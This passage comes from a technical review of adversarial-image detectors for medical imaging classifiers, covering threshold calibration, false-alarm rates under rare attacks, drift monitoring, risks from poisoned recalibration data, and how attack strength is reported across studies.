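2. Fit the detector to the fitting set, then freeze it.
3. Score the n images in the calibration set and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Take the score with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where α is the target false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
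5. Measure the false-alarm rate on the test set.

With 199 calibration images and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, k is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th-lowest score. A new clean image exceeds this threshold only if its score ranks in the top ten of all 200. If it is equally likely to take any rank, the chance of that is 10/200, or 5%. Yun and colleagues prove this for any score that stays fixed during calibration. The scores don't have to follow a normal distribution, but the rule needs at least 19 calibration images for a target of 5% and 99 for a target of 1%.

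The argument depends on the new image and the calibration images being exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. This is true of random draws from the same scanners and patients, but may not be true of images from a scanner added after calibration.

A common shortcut is to flag scores more than three standard deviations from the mean, which would give a false-alarm rate of 0.27% if scores were normally distributed. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) used this rule on chest X-rays in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, and in one test it flagged 10.9% of ordinary adult images. Setting the threshold by ranking calibration scores avoids relying on the shape of the distribution.

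The calibration images have to be separate from the fitting images, because a detector gives lower scores to images it was fitted to. Suppose a detector scores images by squared Mahalanobis distance, D², using a mean and covariance estimated from 10,000 images with 1,024 Gaussian features each. The average D² of those images is exactly 1,024, but new clean images average about 1,141. A threshold of 1,100 would flag about 5% of the fitting images and about three-quarters of the new ones. Li and Zhu set their threshold on training images, but they used about 78,000 of them and regularised the covariance, and the false-alarm rate on test images seems to have stayed close to 5%.

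Splitting by patient matters because two images of the same person tend to have similar scores. In Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, one test set has 25,596 chest X-rays from only 2,797 patients, or about nine each. If the scores of one patient's images have a correlation of ρ, and each patient has m images, then n images carry about as much information as

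n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With nine images per patient and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 images are worth only 200. Using one random image per patient is the simplest remedy.

### How far the real rate can be from the target

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that a hospital might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that this may not satisfy a user who has only one set, which could be unlucky. With 199 calibration images, the true false-alarm rate has a 95% chance of lying between about 2.4% and 8.4%. The error doesn't average out over time, because the hospital applies the same threshold to every later image. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also notes that if the calibration scores happen to be low, all new images tend to look more unusual than they are.

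Yun and colleagues measured how the size of the calibration set affects false alarms on CIFAR-10 photographs, with a detector based on several internal layers. For each size, they drew 100 random calibration sets, used each to set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, and counted false alarms on the same 5,000 separate images.

| Calibration images | Average false-alarm rate | Standard deviation | 95th percentile |
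|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.25% | 2.00 points | 8.32% |
| 250 | 5.04% | 1.17 points | 7.04% |
| 500 | 5.50% | 0.89 points | 7.12% |
| 1,000 | 5.31% | 0.59 points | 6.20% |
| 2,500 | 5.51% | 0.25 points | 5.76% |

The bottom row looks slightly better than it should because all the sets came from the same 5,000 images, so sets of 2,500 overlap heavily. Still, about 1,000 images seems a reasonable minimum for a target of 5%.

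A hospital that wants more certainty can set the threshold at the 195th of 199 ranked scores instead of the 190th. It can then be about 97% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The average rate falls to 2.5%, but the detector catches fewer attacks. Bates and colleagues derive a limit that holds for all thresholds at once, which is useful if the hospital expects to adjust the threshold later.

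The test set gives a direct check, but it also has sampling error. A standard 95% range for the true rate, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is now the number of test images and z is 1.96. Ten alarms in 1,000 clean images give an observed rate of 1% and a range of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. At 1,000 scans a day, this means anything from 5 to 18 false alarms. With 100 alarms in 10,000 images, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%. The formula assumes independent images. If patients have several each, the better method is to resample whole patients, as Lotfinia and colleagues do.

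Researchers often skip the separate calibration set and choose the threshold that works best on the test images. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists this among ten common mistakes. It is also standard practice in research on finding abnormalities in brain scans, according to *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers, 2025). A hospital cannot choose its threshold that way, so it should expect worse results than such studies report.

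### Why almost every alarm is false

Suppose a hospital processes 1,000 scans a day, and its detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Staff have to check about 50 needless flags every day. Nobody knows how common attacks are, but suppose an attacker alters one scan in 100,000. In 100 days, the hospital can expect:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
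| Clean images | 5,000 | 94,999 | 99,999 |

About one flag in 5,000 is real. In general, the share of flags that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

where π is the share of scans that are adversarial, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change the result. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Setting a threshold for that rate takes about 100,000 calibration images, and confirming it with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 clean test images without a single alarm.

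Test sets that are half adversarial hide this problem. On 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images, the mix that Li and Zhu used, this detector would have an F1 of 0.97 and an accuracy of 97%. At one attack in 100,000 images, its F1 would be 0.0004. Its accuracy would still be 95%, but a program that never raised an alarm would reach 99.999%. The AUROC doesn't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't depend on the mix. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) argues that studies should report the false alarm rate and the detection rate for the same detector, threshold and test set. A hospital can then combine these rates with its own number of scans and its own guess at how common attacks are.

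Computer security has struggled for decades with false alarms when real attacks are rare. Stefan Axelsson described the problem for network intrusions in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors in the field still flagged about one harmless event in 100. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a detector for malicious computer commands produced far more false alarms on live data than its developers had expected, which they traced to the rarity of real attacks.

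The rarity of attacks also affects where to set the threshold. When Yun and colleagues ran FGSM on CIFAR-10 with an ε of eight grey levels, allowing a false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 1% raised the detection rate from 57.7% to 86.8%. If one image in 100,000 is adversarial, this change adds about 13,700 false alarms for each extra attack caught, which would take almost 690 hours to check at three minutes each. The choice depends on how much harm a missed attack would do, but a hospital with no particular reason to expect attacks would probably prefer the 1% false-alarm rate.

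However, attacks may be concentrated. A dishonest clinic, for example, might alter many of the images it sends to one insurer. If 1% of the images in a group of suspicious claims are adversarial, about one in six of the images flagged by the same detector will be adversarial. A detector may therefore be more useful for investigating suspicious claims than for screening every scan.

### What changes the scores of clean images

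All of these figures assume that clean images keep the scores they had during calibration. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists seven ways medical images can differ from a classifier's training data: the type of imaging, the body area, the view, the image quality, the acquisition protocol and pre-processing, the disease or other target, and the group of patients. New scanners, software updates and stronger compression mostly affect quality and processing. A rare disease is a new target, while children and people with implants are new groups of patients. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) simulates several MRI faults, including blur from head movement, ghost images from the heartbeat and stripes from faulty radio pulses.

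A modest change in scores can greatly change the false-alarm rate. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the mean gives a 5% false-alarm rate. If the mean then rises by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 0.645 standard deviations above it, and the false-alarm rate rises to 26%.

| Change in the mean score | A 5% rate becomes | A 1% rate becomes |
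|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1 standard deviation | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Rises by 0.5 | 13% | 3.4% |
| Rises by 1 | 26% | 9% |
| Rises by 2 | 64% | 37% |

At 1,000 scans a day, a rise of one standard deviation in the scores increases daily false alarms from 50 to 260. A fall in the scores would be easier to overlook because staff would see fewer alarms. But the scores of adversarial images would probably fall too, so more attacks would get through.

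Gutbrod and colleagues measured how well detectors could tell ordinary medical images from images taken with other equipment. A high AUROC here is bad for a detector of tampering, because it means that untampered images from other equipment will set off false alarms. On microscope images of tumours from other scanners, the AUROC was 58.6% for a Mahalanobis score at the last hidden layer and 99.2% for one that combined many layers. If the scores were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary images would have a rate of about 9% on images from the other scanners for the last hidden layer, and 96% for the combined score. Early layers respond to colours and edges, which vary between scanners. Adding these layers may help to catch attacks, but it can make the detector almost unusable after a change of equipment.

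The type of image also matters. On brain MRI, where the scanner and type of scan changed, both scores had an AUROC above 96%. The combined score was much worse at recognising a new type of tumour when the scanner stayed the same. This suggests that a new machine may cause more false alarms than a rare disease, at least for scores that use early layers. Anthony and Kamnitsas's pacemaker experiment showed that implants can also raise the score.

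In the largest recent comparison on healthy people, Frotscher and colleagues trained six brain-lesion detection methods on MRI scans of healthy volunteers. Some of these methods compare feature vectors with those of healthy images, much as a neighbour score does. They fixed one threshold per method and applied it to three other groups of healthy people. The false-alarm rates differed widely between the groups and were generally highest on scans from older, weaker 1.5-tesla machines, which were rare in the training data. Training on more healthy scans helped only modestly. These results show that a fixed threshold can be unreliable on new groups, but not how many patients a tampering detector would flag, because the rates count healthy points marked as abnormal within a scan rather than whole scans.

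Zamzmi and colleagues found that a detector with limits set on adult chest X-rays flagged 89.4% of children's X-rays. A hospital that began treating children with the same limits in place would have to check about nine in ten of their images.

The most detailed figures for detectors designed to catch attacks come from tests on everyday photographs. Yun and colleagues set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on clean CIFAR-10 images, then altered other clean images in harmless ways.

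| Change to clean images | False-alarm rate, old threshold | False-alarm rate, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Random noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

Setting a new threshold on images with the same change restored the false-alarm rate every time, without refitting the detector. However, a higher threshold lets more attacks through. In a related test, Yun and colleagues calibrated on cropped images alone. The detection rate was 96.1%, but 22% to 27% of flipped or noisy images triggered false alarms. Calibrating on all three kinds of images brought the false-alarm rate for each close to 5% but lowered the detection rate to 88.4%.

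Some detectors seem to cope better with harmless changes in the images. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports an accuracy of 96.4% on photographs with random noise, the kind of change that caused a 35% false alarm rate in the table. *USAD* (2026) tests whole batches of photographs for attacks. At a threshold that flagged 1% of batches from a slightly different clean collection, it caught almost all batches attacked with PGD at a strength of four grey levels. This is encouraging, but the test benefits from many small disturbances adding up across a batch, and someone who alters a single scan produces only one adversarial image.

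A change can raise the anomaly score without harming the diagnosis. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) found that the performance of mammogram classifiers mostly did not differ significantly between scanners. A detector that flagged every image from a new scanner could therefore send many correctly diagnosed patients for needless review.

### Which patients set off the alarm

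An overall false-alarm rate of 5% can hide large differences between groups of patients. If the rate is 4% for 90% of patients and 14% for the other 10%, the overall rate is still 5%. Outlier detectors are prone to this because they can flag people simply for belonging to a small group, as *FairOD* (2020) warns.

Frotscher and colleagues found that in brain MRI scans of healthy people, false alarms increased with age for every method they tested, probably because brains change with age. Men also had more false alarms than women. More accurate methods generally had smaller gaps between groups.

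The choice of layer can affect fairness as well as detection. Anthony and Kamnitsas trained a network on men's chest X-rays. Under the same normal approximation as before, a threshold set for 5% false alarms on men would flag about 7% of women at the network's last hidden layer and about 21% at the layer most sensitive to sex.

The best evidence on race comes from classifiers that diagnose disease. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. None had a significant difference in AUROC between racial groups. But with a single threshold for all patients, false-positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median gaps of 12 and 6 percentage points. Some groups had higher scores overall, even though the models ranked diseased images above healthy ones about equally well within each group. The same could easily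 happen with anomaly scores, but the study did not include any.

The groups with the fewest false positives also tended to have the most missed diseases. By analogy, adversarial images may be most likely to go undetected in groups that rarely set off the tampering alarm. Hospitals should therefore compare the rates of both false alarms and missed adversarial images across groups. Some difference will appear by chance, particularly in small groups.

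Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise false-alarm rates, and the ranking rule works within a group as it does overall. But each group needs its own calibration images. If a group makes up 10% of patients, a calibration set of 1,000 patients includes only about 100 from that group, and the group's false-alarm rate could easily be 3% or 8% instead of 5%.

### Tampering or an unusual patient

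A Mahalanobis distance of 40 has the same meaning whether it comes from an attack, a rare tumour or a badly positioned patient. A clean-only detector estimates how rare a score is among clean images. To judge whether an image is adversarial, staff would also need to know how common that score is among attacks and how common attacks are:

odds of attack = (share of images that are adversarial / share that are clean) × (frequency of the score among attacks / frequency among clean images)

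Suppose half of all attacks but only one clean image in 1,000 score above the alarm threshold. An alarm then raises the odds of an attack by a factor of 500. If one image in 100,000 is adversarial, the odds are still only about 1 to 200. An alarm therefore suggests that the image is unusual and that the classifier may be unreliable on it, which is reason enough for a person to look at the image, but it is not evidence of fraud.

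Scan files usually record the scanner model, software version and acquisition settings, so staff can check whether a flagged image came from unfamiliar equipment. A software update should also raise the scores of other images from the same machine, so if only one image scores high, the cause is more likely to be that patient or that file.

Setting a separate threshold for each site or scanner removes some predictable false alarms. However, an attacker who can edit a file may be able to change the recorded scanner to one with a more lenient threshold, so the hospital should identify the scanner from a source that the sender cannot alter.

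A second score is most useful if it measures something different from the first. If two scores each flag 5% of clean images independently, both flag only 0.25% of them, or 2.5 a day instead of 50. If each score detects 99% of attacks and their misses are also independent, both still flag about 98% of attacks. Real scores are unlikely to be independent, since an unusual patient may well raise both. The hospital should measure how often both flag the same clean image before relying on the pair.

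One possible score measures how much the classifier's output changes when another network reconstructs the image. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) tested a score of this kind on naturally degraded photographs. The average score was 2.9 to 5.9 times higher when the damage had made a correct answer wrong than when the answer had not changed. Such a score could help staff review the flagged images with doubtful diagnoses first. But it responded to natural damage as well as attacks, so it cannot prove tampering. The most direct check for tampering is to compare the file with the original on the scanner, if the hospital still has the original and the attacker could not reach it.

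### Monitoring for drift

Since a shift can make the threshold wrong without any visible fault, a hospital needs to watch the scores over time. The simplest check is to count the flagged scans each day. At 1,000 scans a day and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the count should nearly always be between about 29 and 71. A count outside this range suggests a problem, although an unusual mix of patients will also sometimes cause one.

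Zamzmi and colleagues recommend a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, for detecting smaller changes. For upward shifts, it is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − c)

where xₜ is the average score on day t, μ₀ the usual average and c a small allowance. Common settings are c = σ/2 and an alarm when S exceeds 4σ, where σ is the normal day-to-day standard deviation of the average. A matching sum tracks downward shifts.

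If the average rises by σ, S grows by about σ/2 a day and passes the limit on about the ninth day. A rule that waits for one daily average more than 3σ above normal would take about six weeks, because its daily chance of an alarm is only 2.3%. With 100 images a day, this shift is a tenth of the standard deviation of individual scores and would raise a 5% false-alarm rate only to about 6%, so CUSUM can detect drift before staff notice extra flags. With these settings, CUSUM also raises a false drift alarm about once a year in each direction.

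In a simulation by Zamzmi and colleagues, a hospital received 100 CT images a day. After a month, the share of images in the wrong orientation rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. CUSUM raised an alarm two days later, while the 3σ rule flagged only one day, a week after the change. CUSUM also quickly detected a similar share of children's X-rays among adult ones, but it had raised several false alarms before the change.

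A hospital might instead want to test whether a day's images are unusual as a group by combining the evidence from each one. Standard formulas for combining evidence can fail here because all the images are compared with the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a widely used formula, has a false-alarm rate of 20.5% instead of the nominal 5% when there are three times as many new images as calibration images. They also derive a correction.

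Drift monitoring is unlikely to reveal a single attack, because one adversarial image hardly moves a daily average, but it could reveal a campaign that alters many images. Staff should therefore look for the cause of a drift alarm before they silence it by adjusting the detector.

### Refitting on data that may contain attacks

The usual response to drift is to collect recent images and use them to recalculate the threshold or refit the whole detector. This works only if the images are clean. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* lists poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data, among the threats that security researchers often leave out of their tests.

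Suppose a hospital recalibrates on 199 recent images and sets the threshold at the 190th-lowest score. If the five highest scores come from adversarial images, the threshold is the 190th of 194 clean scores, and the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to about 2.6%, which looks like an improvement. If the ten highest scores come from adversarial images, the threshold is the lowest of those ten, and the detector will pass every future attack that scores no higher. An attacker needs to supply only about 5% of the calibration images to do this, which is implausible at a large hospital where attacks are rare, but not at a small site where one dishonest clinic sends many of the images.

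Refitting the mean and covariance has a similar effect, because a few adversarial images among the refitting data can inflate the low variances on which the Mahalanobis score relies. Suppose clean images have a variance of 0.01 along some direction, and an attack moves the features by 1 along it. This adds 1²/0.01 = 100 to D². If 1% of the refitting images contain the same attack, the variance roughly doubles and the attack adds only about 49. With 5%, it adds about 16.

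Excluding every flagged image from recalibration raises the false alarm rate, because most flagged images are clean. If the hospital drops the top 5% of scores and resets the threshold to flag 5% of the rest, the new threshold flags about 9.8% of clean images. Doing it again raises the rate to about 14%. Each round narrows the range of images the detector treats as normal, and images from unusual patients are the first to fall outside that range.

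Staff should instead check the flagged images and return any that are not adversarial to the calibration set. It is safer to collect images directly from the scanners, limit how many come from any one sender, and keep the old clean set and threshold for comparison. The hospital should also rerun a stored collection of adversarial images after every refit, because staff cannot tell from clean images whether the detection rate has fallen.

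## How attack strength changes the result

A detection rate describes only the attacked images on which it was measured. Papers often call these attacks "strong" or "weak", but strength can mean three things: how far the attacker may change each pixel, how many steps the attack takes, and how confident the classifier becomes in the wrong answer. These can vary independently, and each affects detection differently.

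### Size, steps and confidence

The perturbation size ε limits how much an attack can change an image, and the number of steps determines how effective the attack is within that limit. At an ε of 0.3/255, one-step FGSM reduced the accuracy of Ma and colleagues' chest X-ray classifier to 16.26%, while BIM with 40 steps reduced it to 1.60% and PGD with 20 steps to 0.56%.

PGD did better than BIM with half as many steps because its steps were larger. Each BIM step changed a pixel by ε/40, so a pixel reached the limit of ε only if all 40 steps changed it in the same direction. If 30 steps brightened it and 10 darkened it, it ended up ε/2 brighter. Each PGD step was ε/10, so a pixel could reach the limit in ten steps and still have ten left to correct any steps in the wrong direction.

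Confidence is easiest to see in the version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that Ma and colleagues used. It stays within ε and tries to lower

max(z_correct − z_rival, −κ)

where z_correct is the logit of the correct diagnosis, z_rival is the largest other logit, and κ is a margin that the attacker chooses. Once the wrong diagnosis leads by κ, pushing further gains nothing. With two diagnoses, a lead of κ gives the wrong one a probability of 1/(1 + e^−κ), which is 50% at κ = 0, 88% at κ = 2 and 99.3% at κ = 5.

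FGSM, BIM and PGD have no setting for the classifier's confidence, so it depends on when they stop and which model's gradients they use. In the experiments of Finlayson and colleagues, white-box PGD raised the classifiers' average confidence to 100.0%. Attacks computed on a substitute model gave 91% to 93%, close to the 90% to 96% for clean images. Both attacks used the same ε and number of steps.

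### Putting ε on one scale

The size of an attack in grey levels is its reported ε multiplied by 255 and divided by the width of the pixel range. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, scaled pixels from −1 to 1, a width of 2, so their ε of 0.02 is about 2.6 grey levels. Li, Pan and Zhu (2020), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?*, scaled pixels from 0 to 1, so the same ε would be 5.1 grey levels. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) describes an ε of 0.021 as a 2.1% change in intensity, which also implies a range of 0 to 1.

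Other papers don't state the pixel range. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues) used attack strengths of 0.004 and 0.008. These look like 1/255 and 2/255 after rounding, so the range was probably 0 to 1. For papers marked "not stated" in the table, the grey levels are calculated for a range of 0 to 1 and would halve if the range were −1 to 1.

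| Study | ε as printed | Pixel range | Grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 0.2/255 to 5/255 | −1 to 1 | 0.2 to 5, or half that |
| Joel and colleagues | 0.004 and 0.008 | Probably 0 to 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Li, Pan and Zhu | 0.005 and 0.01 | 0 to 1 | 1.3 and 2.6 |
| Bortsova and colleagues | 0.01 to 0.06 | −1 to 1 | 1.3 to 7.7 |
| Finlayson and colleagues | 0.02 | Not stated | 5 |
| Li and Zhu | 0.02 and 0.05 | Not stated | 5 and 13 |
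| *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* | 0.021 to 0.3 | 0 to 1 | 5 to 77 |
| Uwimana and Senanayake (illustration only) | Up to 0.3 | Not stated | 77 |

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4 grey levels for biomedical images and reports that tests on everyday photographs commonly use 8.

Some results can't be placed on this scale. Mohandas and Manwani (2023), in *Features Normalisation and Standardisation (FNS)*, fitted a Gaussian to rescaled features of chest X-rays and reported an F1 of 100% against FGSM, BIM, PGD and MIM. They give the number of steps, seven for BIM and PGD and three for MIM, but not ε. Li and Zhu's best F1 on the same collection of X-rays was 97.5%, but without ε we can't tell whether the newer detector is better or was tested on easier attacks.

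Other papers limit the overall length of the change instead of the change to each pixel. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) does this on handwritten digits. On a 28 × 28 image with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a length of 1.0 allows a change of about nine grey levels in every pixel, or a change from black to white in one pixel. On a 224 × 224 colour image, the same length allows a change of only two-thirds of a grey level everywhere. The paper's detectors caught every attack on the digits, but their false-alarm rate rose with the size of attack considered, from under 3% at lengths up to 0.2 to about 17% at 1.0 and 80% at 3.0. For a detector like this, a detection rate and a false-alarm rate should be reported together only if they come from the same ε.

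### Scans with more than 256 levels

X-ray and CT files usually store at least 12 bits per pixel, or 4,096 levels. If the software maps that whole range to 256 grey levels, each grey level covers 16 stored levels. An attacker who can edit the file can therefore change a pixel by four stored levels, which is a quarter of a grey level.

The conversion affects how much of the change reaches the classifier. If the software keeps fractions of a grey level, the whole change gets through. Rounding to whole grey levels doesn't remove the change either, because the stored values of a 12-bit scan fall at all points between those levels. Raising each value by a quarter of a level therefore moves about a quarter of the pixels up to the next level and leaves the rest unchanged. The average change is the same as before rounding, so a coordinated attack can keep much of its effect. Rounding reliably removes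 changes smaller than half a grey level only when the original image already had whole grey levels.

CT software often shows only part of the stored range, called a window, which also affects the size of an attack. If a window of 1,024 stored levels fills the 256 grey levels, each grey level covers only four stored levels, and changes to pixels well outside the window have no effect. The attack's size also depends on the maximum value that the software divides by. An ε of 1/255 of the full 16-bit range is 257 stored levels. In a scan that uses only 4,096 levels, this is about 16 grey levels, so a tester who reports it as one grey level understates the attack by a factor of about 16.

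The safest procedure is to save the altered image in the hospital's file format, load it with the clinical software, and measure the attack strength ε on the numbers the classifier receives.

### When a larger ε stops making a better test

Bortsova and colleagues measured the damage from attacks of six sizes, all computed on a substitute model. They also shuffled each perturbation at random across the image, which keeps its size but destroys its spatial pattern. The table gives the classifiers' average AUC at four of the sizes.

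| ε in grey levels | X-ray, FGSM | X-ray, PGD | Retina, FGSM | Retina, shuffled FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1.3 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 2.6 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| 5.1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| 7.7 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.73 |

On retinal images, strengthening FGSM beyond about five grey levels did not make it more effective, while the shuffled version became more and more harmful. Above that strength, part of the damage comes from the loss of image quality, and a detector may be responding to noise that any quality check would catch.

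How large a change must be before people notice it also depends on the type of image. The paper's first authors compared images side by side and found a change of 2.6 grey levels faintly visible on X-rays but almost invisible on retinal photographs and tissue slides. They did not test radiologists, who might notice more, or less if they were in a hurry. Balli and colleagues found that above an ε of about 0.2, their CT network failed because the image was badly distorted.

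A larger ε does not guarantee a more harmful attack either. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, a one-step attack of five grey levels reduced a DenseNet-121's accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%. Accuracy was 64.0% when ε was doubled, although the paper says it fell steadily. The difference is three of 150 images and is probably chance. At 77 grey levels, accuracy was 34.7%, about what guessing among three classes would give. Ma and colleagues reduced their X-ray classifier's accuracy to 1.90% using FGSM with at most one grey level. Since ε doesn't predict the harm, it has to be measured for each classifier.

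### Why detection rises so steeply

For a Mahalanobis score, detection can go from poor to near-perfect over a narrow range of ε. If an attack moves the features in proportion to ε, the squared distance it adds grows with ε², so doubling ε quadruples it.

With 1,024 Gaussian features, as before, clean images average a D² of 1,024 and the cut-off is about 1,100. We assume that an attack of one grey level adds 40 to D².

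| ε in grey levels | Added to D² | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 8% |
| 1 | 40 | 22% |
| 2 | 160 | 95% |
| 4 | 640 | 100% |

The figure of 40 is invented, and real features don't move in exact proportion to ε. But a detector that catches every attack at a strength of five grey levels could still miss most attacks at one grey level.

Li, Pan and Zhu provide some evidence that a weak attack can change a diagnosis and still escape detection. For their detector, they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18, using only clean optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. PGD at 1.3 grey levels made the ordinarily trained classifier misdiagnose 885 of 1,000 attacked scans. Across these and 1,000 clean scans, adding the detector reduced total errors by only 73, counting every rejected clean scan as an error. For instance,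 if the detector rejected 50 clean scans that the classifier had diagnosed correctly, it caught only about 123 of the 885 harmful attacks.

Li and Zhu's similar detector apparently caught every white-box iterative attack on chest X-rays when the nominal perturbation size was five grey levels. The studies used different images and networks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the comparison is still a good reason not to assume that the X-ray result holds for smaller perturbations.

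### Cancer images at one and two grey levels

Joel and colleagues ran the most thorough medical comparison of detectors on small perturbations. They trained a VGG16, an older convolutional network, to recognise malignancy in lung nodules on CT, breast lesions on mammograms and brain lesions on MRI. They trained five detectors on clean images and BIM attacks, and tested them on FGSM, PGD and BIM. The table shows the detectors' percentage accuracy on a mixture of clean and PGD-attacked images.

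| Detector | CT, ε = 1 | CT, ε = 2 | Mammogram, ε = 1 | Mammogram, ε = 2 | MRI, ε = 1 | MRI, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 92.2 |
| DenseNet | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 93.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.1 | 96.9 | 75.6 | 84.2 | 93.9 | 95.3 |
| SVM | 92.6 | 96.2 | 74.4 | 82.0 | 83.9 | 84.1 |
| Random forest | 90.6 | 95.8 | 67.1 | 78.9 | 86.9 | 97.9 |

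The ResNet and DenseNet detectors take the image itself as input, and the other three use features from a separate DenseNet, so none of them uses the diagnostic classifier's own layers. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well a detector inside the VGG16 would work. They suggest that a network trained for the purpose can find a one-grey-level pattern in the pixels, at least on CT and mammograms.

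With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, each of these accuracies is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images that pass. An accuracy of 90% could mean that the detector catches 80% of attacks with no false alarms, or that it catches all attacks but raises false alarms on 20% of clean images.

Missed attacks and false alarms can be separated for one detector, the random forest. On MRI at two grey levels, its accuracy was exactly 97.9% against each of the three attacks, most likely because it caught every attack and its only errors were false alarms on 4.2% of clean images. If the false-alarm rate was the same at one grey level, its accuracy of 70.9% against BIM means that it caught only 46% of those attacks.

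At a strength of one grey level, a BIM attack cut the MRI classifier's accuracy to 50.00% on an even mixture of clean and attacked images. Since the classifier was 92.4% accurate on clean images, it must have been right on about 7.6% of the attacked ones. This matches its error rate on clean images, so the attack appears to have flipped almost every answer, including the wrong ones. The random forest failed to detect about half of the attacked images, so many changed diagnoses would have gone unnoticed. Joel and colleagues say that attacks too small to detect are also less likely to change the diagnosis, but this may be true only well below one grey level.

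No attack was consistently the hardest to detect. On CT, the random forest did worst against BIM, the attack it was trained on. At one grey level, it scored 81.2% against BIM and 93.9% against FGSM. On MRI, the ResNet detector did worst against FGSM, scoring 73.3% compared with 85.8% against BIM.

Detection also depended on the size of the attacks used in training. Training on smaller attacks made the detectors better at catching small changes, but when the attacks were too small, clean and attacked images were so similar that the detectors learned little.

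### Detection compared with adversarial training

Joel and colleagues also compared the ResNet detector with adversarial training. They used the basic iterative method (BIM) with a perturbation size of one grey level and measured diagnostic accuracy on a mixture of clean and adversarial images.

| Defence | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.58% | 50.18% | 50.00% |
| Detector | 75.63% | 76.43% | 74.07% |
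| Adversarial training | 75.76% | 66.61% | 87.88% |
| Both | 77.59% | 70.36% | 79.99% |

An adversarially trained classifier has to diagnose attacked images correctly, whereas a detector only has to remove them. Attacked images that the detector removes are left out of the score, but clean images that it removes count as errors. A detector can therefore score at most the classifier's accuracy on clean images, which was 75.4% on CT, 76.4% on mammograms and 92.4% on MRI. The detector reached this maximum on CT and mammograms.

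On MRI it fell well short, probably because the detector missed more than a quarter of the BIM attacks. The detector's accuracy against BIM was 85.8%. The diagnostic accuracy in the table matches the roughly 74% expected if all the detector's errors were missed attacks, rather than the roughly 66% expected if they were all false alarms. The detector therefore probably raised few false alarms.

Using both defences gave the best result on CT, but adversarial training alone did better on MRI and the detector alone did better on mammograms. A hospital shouldn't assume that adding a second defence helps.

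### Attacks that change as little as possible

DeepFool searches for the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer rather than using a fixed ε, which leaves less for a detector to find. Uwimana and Senanayake included it in their tests on blood cell images, which two networks classified as healthy or infected with malaria. They set the detector's threshold so that 95% of one group of images, either clean or attacked, fell on the correct side. The table shows the share of the other group that also fell on the correct side.

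| Score and network | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, VGG-19 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 75.96% | 98.11% |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet-18 | 99.99% | 97.98% | 76.22% | 98.90% |
| LID, VGG-19 | 99.96% | 96.87% | 74.48% | 75.93% |
| LID, ResNet-18 | 96.84% | 95.61% | 63.59% | 73.09% |

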